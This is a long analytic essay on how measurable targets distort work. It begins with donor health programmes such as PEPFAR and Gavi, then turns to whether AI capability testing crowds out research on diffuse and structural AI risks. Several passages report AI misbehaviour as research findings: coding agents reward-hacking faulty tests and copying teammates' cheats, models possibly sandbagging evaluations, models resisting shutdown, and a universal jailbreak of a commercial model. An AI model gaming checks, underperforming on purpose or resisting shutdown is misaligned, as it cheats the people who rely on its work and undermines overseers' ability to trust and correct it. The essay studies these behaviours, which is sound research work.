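Targets create reporting work even when no bonus depends on them. *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR's Influence on the Health System* (Lohman, Hagopian and colleagues, 2016) surveyed senior health officials in all 112 of Uganda's districts. Of these officials, 81% said PEPFAR had improved their ability to monitor services other than HIV care, while 11% thought it had reduced it. Many mentioned training in handling data, and 80 mentioned computers, internet access or data storage. Fifty-nine said that monitoring of other services had become part of HIV monitoring, so one visit to a clinic could cover both.

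The officials complained about how much data PEPFAR's partners asked for and who received it. Thirty-seven thought HIV monitoring received too much money and attention. Twenty-two mentioned the extra work of collecting data, and 21 objected to writing a separate report for each HIV programme. Another 20 said they didn't receive the data that HIV programmes collected in their own districts.

These are the opinions of officials looking back over about six years at a programme that had given them equipment and staff. PEPFAR also paid for the study. The share of districts with a statistics graduate in charge of health data rose from 9% to 45%, but the share that monitored private clinics hardly changed. A companion analysis of district records found no meaningful improvement or deterioration in the health system. Monitoring skills may have improved without making much difference to patients.

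A government can burden its own clinics in the same way. *Aligning vertical interventions to health systems* (Kawonga, Blaauw and Fonn, 2012) counted 201 items of HIV data on the official forms in one South African district, some of them duplicates. The national treasury had set money aside for HIV treatment and required separate reports on it, so treatment figures bypassed the ordinary district information system and didn't reach the district's health managers.

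Much of this information was missing in any case. At three of the four treatment sites, staff didn't use five of the six treatment forms because they found them too complicated. The forms were better suited to reporting on a programme than to running a clinic, and some staff designed their own registers to track patients eligible for treatment because the official forms didn't seem to let them do so.

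Monitoring can also make staff more accountable for their work. For *The impact of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) service scale-up*, Topp, Black and colleagues (2015) interviewed 60 health workers and 180 patients at four Zambian health centres and observed each centre for at least two weeks. In the HIV departments, outside supervision and better records had made it easier to see how well individuals and teams performed. The other departments still collected poor data, and their managers had little control over staff. But at one centre, the manager used the HIV department's higher standards and morale to improve the rest, holding meetings for the whole staff and combining HIV care with outpatient care. Good practice could evidently spread beyond the measured service, but only if someone worked to spread it.

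### When the number becomes the goal

A broad aim can narrow to what people can count, even if nobody falsifies a figure or neglects a patient. Walsh and Warren did something like this in 1979 when they ranked health programmes by deaths prevented and left out the time people save when they have a water supply.

A more recent example is Gavi, which pays for vaccines and also gives countries grants to strengthen their health systems. In November 2011 its board decided that, from 2012, new grants would depend partly on performance. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) makes clear that "performance" meant immunisation results. A country could therefore receive a grant for its whole health system but earn the performance payment through vaccination alone.

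This is reasonable enough, since Gavi exists to get children vaccinated. Vaccination is also a fair sign of a working health system, because it requires refrigerators, transport, records and staff. But a ministry that spent its grant on midwives or a laboratory might save lives without earning anything extra, while one that sent more vaccination teams into villages could expect a payment. In effect, Gavi attached a vertical reward, for vaccination, to horizontal funding for the whole health system. The payment rules don't show how ministries spent the grants, so harm from this reward is plausible but unproven.

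Judging a whole health system by its vaccination reports could have been a serious mistake. Guinea and Liberia were among the countries with particularly wide gaps between officially reported vaccination coverage and the coverage found in surveys, and Ebola overwhelmed both countries a few years later.

### Why keep targets, and how to check them

Targets make failure easier to detect. Lim and colleagues could expose the exaggeration because Gavi had promised a fixed payment for a result that researchers could check with households. If Gavi had given the same $290 million for "better clinics", it would have been much harder to show that it had paid for progress that never happened. Clear targets also help to raise money, as Cueto observed of the child health campaigns of the 1980s.

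The *Lancet* findings didn't persuade everyone that Gavi should stop paying for results. In its 2008 response, the Center for Global Development blamed weak checking and proposed better verification and perhaps penalties for persistent cheating. This defence of paying for results works only if someone can check the results independently. A later working group at the Center reported that just 11% of developing countries had data on maternal deaths other than estimates by international agencies. A donor who paid a country for each maternal death prevented would therefore struggle to tell how many had been prevented.

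Gavi had already carried out audits in 2002 and 2003. Malaria Matters, quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that auditors followed the data trail in four health districts per country. They could catch a district office that had inflated its clinics' totals, but would probably have missed a nurse who ticked a box without giving the injection. Four districts are also a small sample of a country.

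In 2014, Gavi introduced stricter rules for its health-system grants. Countries had to carry out two household surveys every five years and arrange independent checks of their official data. If the official and survey figures differed by more than 5%, they had to explain why and plan improvements. Fan and McQueston welcomed the change but were unsure whether it would make reports more accurate or only uncover errors.

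Gavi reports that countries increasingly meet its requirements for collecting and using data, but the difference between official and survey estimates has been stable since 2017. By this measure, the data have not improved, and countries may be treating the requirements as another target.

Surveys usually give national figures only every few years, while a health ministry needs to know this month which districts are short of vaccine. Donors also tend to pay for survey fieldwork and daily allowances but not for statisticians' salaries. According to the Center's working group, this encourages staff to prolong fieldwork and can crowd out a statistics office's basic work.

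Diaconu and colleagues found that schemes increased the use of services most when they adjusted payments for the quality of care and how fairly it reached different groups. Simpler payments for each service or target did worse. But most schemes relied on clinics' own records. Thirty-two studies described some way of verifying these records, but only four mentioned national statistics or special household surveys.

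The contrast between DPT and measles suggests a stronger safeguard, which is not to base payment on figures that staff report themselves. A donor could pay according to household surveys and leave clinic records for managers to use, so that a nurse would gain nothing by inflating the records. The drawback is that, with two surveys every five years, a country that vaccinated more children this year might wait two or three years to find out whether it had earned any money.

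## Has capability testing displaced other AI safety work?

The evidence on whether capability testing has displaced other AI safety work is indirect. It suggests that testing may compete with other safety work for skilled people, and that a shortage of money is a smaller problem. AI safety has no check comparable to the household surveys that let researchers catch governments that had exaggerated their vaccination figures. Such a check would require records of what researchers worked on before the boom in capability testing, and some idea of what they would have done without it.

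### Money, people and time

In health, single-disease programmes were most likely to harm other services where nurses were scarce. Harm should also be more likely when the budget is fixed or only the measured task is rewarded.

The budget for AI safety isn't fixed. Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and its $160 million grant to the alignment organisation Resolution shows it still spends heavily on work other than capability tests. A funder whose budget is growing this fast can pay for more tests without cutting anything else. Smaller budgets, such as a government institute's annual funding or the computing power a company sets aside for safety, may still be fixed.

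People are scarcer. In the rough count from 2025, about 100 of some 600 technical safety staff worked at organisations that mainly evaluate models. If a fifth of them, to pick an illustrative figure, would otherwise have studied diffuse risks, that research has lost 20 people. That is only 3% of the technical field, but so few people seem to study diffuse risks that 20 more might transform the subject. If the staff at these organisations would instead have gone into interpretability or ordinary software jobs, research on diffuse risks has lost almost nobody.

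Testers are themselves short of time and computing power. According to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach the limit on its use. Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

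Outside testers can have little time to assess a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the biological risks of OpenAI's latest model. The testers got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. They received updated versions on 6 November and submitted their final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

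Growth in grants doesn't lengthen an eighteen-day testing period. Testers will probably use most of that time to run tests they have already built, which puts unfamiliar risks at a disadvantage. Tests therefore compete with each other for time, but they don't compete with research that doesn't need early access to a model, such as an economist's study of job loss.

Some testing may also be redundant. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 192 language models did on eight safety benchmarks. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. About ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the individual benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. These savings apply to sets of questions about a model's behaviour, and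 wouldn't lower the cost of Canal's software flaws. Still, they suggest that developers could free some computing power and staff time without learning much less about their models.

### What gets a tester noticed

There seem to be no published figures on whether people who test for dangerous capabilities earn more or are promoted sooner than other safety researchers, though they may get more attention. Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was new, that the rewards favour dramatic capability results over more useful ones.

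Journalists and social media users spread the news that a model can do something frightening, but they are less interested in its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%, so a tester gains little from measuring the rate. Developers benefit from frightening results too, because evidence that a model could help a hacker is also evidence that it is good at programming. They can promote such results through their system cards and their choice of who gets access to the model.

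In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this attention is part of the reward for the measured task. Leicht's argument that dramatic tests hurt research on propensities is plausible, but that research is also technical work on AI models. The argument is no reason to think that the tests reduce work on structural risks. Propensities also don't look neglected in published research, since AI conferences accept far more papers on alignment training than on dangerous-capability tests.

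Leicht also worried that everyone would learn to ignore alarming test results if the results had no consequences. If a company releases a model despite testers' concerns and nothing bad happens, opponents of regulation can cite the episode when testers next raise the alarm. He wanted tests to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations".

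Some test results now have consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI have both strengthened their safeguards after models reached or approached a threshold. Outside testers can also prompt changes. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biology filters switched off, and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The public may never have been at risk, because every version with the full safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

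Other results have had less certain effects. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with only six hours of expert work. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer also complained that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute in any case.

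### Has testing held back regulation?

An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has made the most direct accusation of crowding out. The adviser argues that testing prevents harm only if the law stops companies from releasing models that do badly, and no such law existed. According to the adviser, people who feared human extinction should have campaigned for one, but they set up testing organisations instead, which diverted money and attention from the campaign.

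The adviser thinks testing also made strict laws less likely. Testing leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. Testers also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which makes them reluctant to criticise. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

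People who replied to the adviser pointed to existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One of them credited testers with helping to get such laws passed. Legislators also find it hard to require tests that do not yet exist. If testing organisations already exist, a law only has to make companies work with them. Another reply drew a comparison with the early regulation of medicines in the United States, where the government did not require manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules had prepared the way.

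The recent history of state law fits this account. Companies wrote the first frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish one. By April 2026, Transformer had reported on an Illinois bill that would build on the California and New York laws by verifying that companies follow their own safety policies. Illinois has since passed a law requiring annual audits.

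Without company frameworks to copy, legislators might have written broader laws, so we can't conclude that testing sped up regulation. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks closely resembles the companies' own and leaves out most diffuse risks. Leaving these out of the law may be a more serious form of displacement than the one the adviser describes, because a legal definition can last for decades. But the European Union drew on the same companies' experience and still included democracy and the concentration of power, so legislators didn't have to copy the companies' omissions.

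The adviser says that testing organisations suit employees and funders who care about extinction but don't want to say so in public, which also weakens the adviser's claim about diverted resources. Such people would probably not have joined a public campaign for a ban, so the campaign may have lost little when they chose testing. One sympathetic reader suggested a more realistic alternative, giving the money to groups like Palisade Research, which is known for a demonstration of AI models resisting shutdown. But that money would still have gone to technical work on AI models.

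Another reader suggested that testing could do harm by reassuring officials. Officials who hear that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may relax, and later wish someone had pressed them to prepare. This could happen even if testing took no money or staff from other safety work.

### What a test can't rule out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also warns about false reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. They mainly argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

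Testers can partly manage this problem when the danger is human misuse. They only need to be better than likely attackers at getting harmful help out of the model, and they can have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. But a model with harmful aims of its own might use abilities that no tester discovered, or deliberately do badly on a test. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests will give early warning, because a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the milder one that testers were watching for.

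Given these limits, capability testing would displace other safety work if officials or company leaders took a reassuring result as proof of safety and stopped funding other precautions. A developer can avoid this by assuming the worst when a result is unclear, as Anthropic did for its lower biological threshold. For the higher threshold, however, Anthropic relied partly on weaknesses that experts had seen in the model's work, the kind of inference that Barnett and Thiergart distrust. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends mapping what developers can't measure as well as what they can, which would at least make it harder to mistake an untested risk for a small one.

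Barnett and Thiergart want testing to continue, alongside better security, outside audits and more research on risks. They also mention that tests can give early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate, and can draw attention to a worrying concentration of power in the companies or governments that develop the most capable systems. Critics tend to overlook these uses. Testing could therefore help people who study diffuse and structural risks, which would make k negative.

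A testing body can also employ people to work on problems it can't test. Four researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which is about safety research that nobody knows how to check reliably. If the boom in testing helped to create the institute, it also helped to pay for this work, though one paper doesn't show how the institute divides its staff between testing and other research.

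### Does fear of one risk reduce concern about another?

There is some experimental evidence on a related complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps, such as critics' claim that this talk increases hype and investment in AI. Even if hype has grown, the talk may not have caused it, and more hype need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The same questions about cause and effect apply to the claim that capability testing has displaced other safety work.

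In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news about AI's existential risks affects public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

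Reading about existential risk had these effects:

| What people rated | First measurement | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

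These significance tests correct for the large number of comparisons. The drop of 0.42 points is the only real sign of distraction, and it just missed the usual threshold of P < 0.05 (P = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. If anything, the headlines made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

This is good evidence that a few news stories about extinction don't make the public care less about present harms, but we can't infer much from it about budgets, because money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Participants also answered soon after reading, while a research field forms over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but as leaving open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise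 and regulatory attention.

The experiments also divided risks by how extreme and distant they are, not by how easy they are to measure. Job loss counted as an immediate risk, although it is diffuse. A bioweapon made with AI help would be a catastrophe, but companies can test whether their models could help someone make one.

Public concern doesn't seem to determine what companies test for. Participants consistently saw bias, misinformation and job loss as more pressing than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Yet company frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A more relevant experiment would show an alarming capability test result to half of a group of grant-makers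 or government officials, then ask everyone in the group to divide a fixed sum among AI risks.

### When AI does the measurable work

AI systems are starting to do safety research, which could shift the balance between capability testing and other safety work more than any funder's decision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small, openly available models. The problems included deception, unsafe answers to disguised requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. The methods were scored on three to five public benchmarks.

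The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

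Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' winning method was typically the best of about 150 attempts. But an employer might not care, since agents can make that many attempts cheaply.

The agents' success depended on good benchmarks. When they trained a model against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, much as some health ministries raised their reported vaccination rates more than their real ones. Where no benchmark exists, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make experiments slow. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

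AI has been much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs that safety researchers had already judged. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts. Each model's score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

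Human experts find this hard too. The researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by adding discussions and keeping only pairs where the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. One reader objected that the researchers and the model could both have done better, since the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web. All the proposals were for AI safety experiments, so the test doesn't show whether a model could compare an experiment on deception with a study of voters' influence.

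Models do far better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and compared how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

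One explanation, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that developers can improve an AI's general abilities by training it, scoring it and trying again, but they can't safely release an AI that may have harmful aims just to see what it does. Safety researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence and argue about what it means. Bowkis and colleagues say that people's judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks, including deciding how to divide resources among lines of research. If people can't recognise a good answer, they can't train a model by rewarding it for one, and a model rewarded for their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

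Automation could still help neglected problems by freeing people to work on them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that if AI takes over "number-go-up tasks", where anyone can check the score, researchers will have more time to work out how AI might cause harm and to design new measures. For example, if a team has six people on measurable problems and four on everything else, and agents take over the work of five of the six, moving those five would increase the number of people on the other work from four to nine.

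But the team's manager might prefer to have the five supervise hundreds of agents on more measurable problems. The other work would then still have only four people, who might also have to compete with the agents for computing power. Agents have made measurable results much cheaper, so a manager who wants visible results for each dollar has good reason to choose this. frmsaul also wants people to build more benchmarks for safety research, which would extend automation to new problems but use some of the time that automation frees. And if Wei Dai is right that fixing visible problems brings deployment forward, fixing them faster would leave less time for the less visible ones.

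### A study that could find displacement

The best available test would be a difference-in-differences study of AI companies. Researchers would record the staff, spending and papers each company devoted to each area of risk before and after it adopted a frontier safety framework, then compare the changes with those at companies without one over the same period.

For example, suppose two companies each have 10 people working on diffuse risks, and only one adopts a framework. Two years later, that company has 12 people working on them and the other has 16. The study would estimate that the first company has four fewer people than it would have had without the framework, even though its team grew.

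The comparison would require the companies to have been on similar paths before adopting frameworks, and they probably weren't. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the first adopters, were growing unusually fast and were already interested in extreme risks. Comparing them with a small developer would repeat the problem with PEPFAR, whose recipients differed greatly from the comparison countries from the start. Data from several years before adoption would show whether the companies' safety teams had been growing at similar rates. Because companies adopted frameworks at different times, researchers could also compare early adopters with later ones.

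AI companies also hire from one another, which could cause the study to miss displacement. Suppose that, without any frameworks, both companies' diffuse-risk teams would have grown from ten people to 16. The first company then adopts a framework and fills its new testing team with four people from its own diffuse-risk team and four from its rival's. Both diffuse-risk teams end with 12 people. Because they grew equally, the study would find no displacement, although testing had taken eight people from work on diffuse risks. Researchers could detect this by using published papers and professional profiles to see where new testers had worked before.

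The sample would also be small, with only about a dozen frameworks by late 2025. Now that California requires large developers to publish a framework, few suitable companies without one will remain, so the most useful data are from before 2026. Some companies probably built testing teams before they announced a framework, so a study that used the announcement date would probably miss part of the change. The date of the first job advertisements for testers would be a better starting point.

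Most of these figures aren't public, and published papers are a poor substitute. An auditor could ask for confidential staff numbers and release only totals for each area of risk. Companies shouldn't classify the jobs themselves, because one that wanted to look balanced could relabel a bioweapons team as "societal resilience". Two outsiders could independently classify each job without knowing the company or the year, and count an engineer who splits the week evenly between two areas as half a person in each.

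Funders could learn something useful sooner from their old rankings of applications. Many funders rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. A funder that had kept its rankings could remove the capability-testing grants and see which rejected projects it would have funded instead. If most of those were on interpretability, testing had taken very little funding from work on diffuse risks at that funder. This would miss researchers who never applied because they expected a rejection, so the funder would also need to ask people who had left the field what they had wanted to work on.

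## Can diffuse and structural AI risks be measured?

A funder supporting work on diffuse or structural risks needs a way to tell whether those risks are growing. The four best-known accounts of these risks describe quite different things, so the evidence to look for depends on the account. In one of them, official statistics would look better as the problem got worse.

### What would people notice?

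Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, it was an accident or misuse. If the risk would have been about the same, it is structural, and its cause lies in the situation. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

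One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. If such pressure is the real cause, similar failures should recur at companies with different staff and technology, and become more common as competition intensifies.

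Paul Christiano described a different mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work, which helps most with goals that are easy to measure. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and persuading voters is easier than helping them work out what is true. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap in progress between easily measured goals and other goals, until the goals society can measure determine its direction. A police force might then reduce complaints by suppressing them.

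The sign of this would be official figures improving while independent ones don't. Household surveys exposed exaggerated vaccination figures this way, but they worked because families had no reason to mislead the survey teams. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems eventually manipulate what citizens believe as well, so a survey of how safe people feel would look good. He expects people to get richer for a while and doubts there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

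Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts sudden catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her scenario for 2040, fake media, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have already worn down trust and the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

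If harms were accumulating like this, recovery should get slower. Banks and hospitals might take longer and longer to restore normal service after outages of similar size. But a society that has had no serious shock provides little data on recovery. For example, it was not clear how weak West Africa's health systems were until the Ebola outbreak.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is real and that a theory should reflect it. She proposes a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves it to others to set the critical thresholds and acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early warning signs to look for, so the objection mostly stands for now.

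Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the account with the most specific indicators in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition will push organisations to use it, and people will lose their leverage even if no AI system seeks power. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as can happen in countries that depend on oil revenue.

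Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of the American economy, which has stayed at about 60% for over a century and which they would expect to fall. They also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws.

Household income would be a poor indicator. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of their scenario in which people stay wealthy but lose their say in how the economy develops. If a government shared out the profits of AI, incomes might stay high while citizens came to depend on the state for nearly everything.

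*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far, but it could fail, so a rise in the indicators would be better evidence for the scenarios than how plausible they sound.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Researchers can test some structural effects in a laboratory by changing an AI system's surroundings but not the system itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments on AI agents that write software. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

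Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost all the cheats but left them in the file, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat (34%) still cheated.

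In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%.

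These rates came from only one of the two problems that Vaid used in the networks. No agent cheated on the other, which accounted for a third of the results. The total of 20,111 agents overstates the size of the study, because Vaid counts an agent again in every round. The network experiment had 2,292 distinct agents, which Vaid counts as 9,167. Agents also sometimes cheated without a cheater to copy. In a separate experiment, 14% did so after seeing six honest teammates fail.

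Even so, the results are good evidence that testing one agent at a time can miss a serious problem. Such a test would have found the 7% and missed the 94%, although the model was the same. This is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by structure. An engineer could reduce the cheating by changing what the file shows, without retraining the model.

The experiments don't measure how often this happens in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem. Most of the experiments, including all the networks, used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so which model copies less may depend on the setting.

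### Young workers and AI

Job loss is easier to study because governments and payroll companies already count jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

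A 19% gap in employment between exposed and less exposed occupations can arise from a smaller fall in the exposed ones. If both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89, a fall of 11%. People changing occupations can also widen the gap. If each group starts with 100 young workers and ten move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, the groups now have 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. That would still matter to the ten people, who may have wanted the other career, but it is a much smaller harm than 18% of workers losing their jobs.

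It is also hard to say how much of the gap AI caused. Brookings explains that several prominent studies look for a correlation between occupations' estimated exposure to AI and their employment records. An employer that stops hiring for some other reason will also tend to have fewer young workers, since most of its experienced staff are already there. If such employers are concentrated in exposed occupations, the result will look like an effect of AI.

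SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This makes it less likely that a quirk in ADP's data explains the effect. However, ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so any decline before then must have had another cause.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They care about jobs partly because jobs give workers leverage over employers and governments. Payroll records show who has a job, but they don't measure that leverage, such as whether a strike would have any effect.

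### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by two researchers at Anthropic and two outside it, looks for signs of lost agency in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows someone's true values, the paper mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation scores as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or if the user leaves many decisions to Claude.

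Other Claude models sorted the conversations. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

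The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the belief, so asking people whether AI had misled them would have missed many cases. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

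Rates this low are sensitive to even rare labelling errors. If the sorting model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. When the researchers compared the model's labels with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case labelled severe would still count as within one level.

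The most worrying result is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is close to what Christiano predicted. Approval is easy to measure, and a company that trained its model to maximise it could make the model worse for its users. The result is only a correlation, and people who rate chatbot conversations may be unusual, but it is more direct evidence for his mechanism than anything in the employment data.

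The study also shows how a large question can narrow when researchers try to measure it. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about people losing influence over whole societies. Privacy restrictions limited the new study to single conversations, so it measured whether one person might be misled or might hand over a decision. The researchers say they chose a kind of disempowerment that is "tractable to investigate", and describe the loss of influence over society as more permanent and structural.

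They suggest a link between the two, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that no longer reflects human values. The conversations can't show whether this is happening.

### Compared with what?

Unlike the employment study, the conversation study has no comparison group, because nobody knows how often people were misled or handed over their decisions before they had chatbots. Friends also encourage bad ideas and help write break-up messages, and some people consulted fortune tellers, so users who turned to Claude instead may be no worse off.

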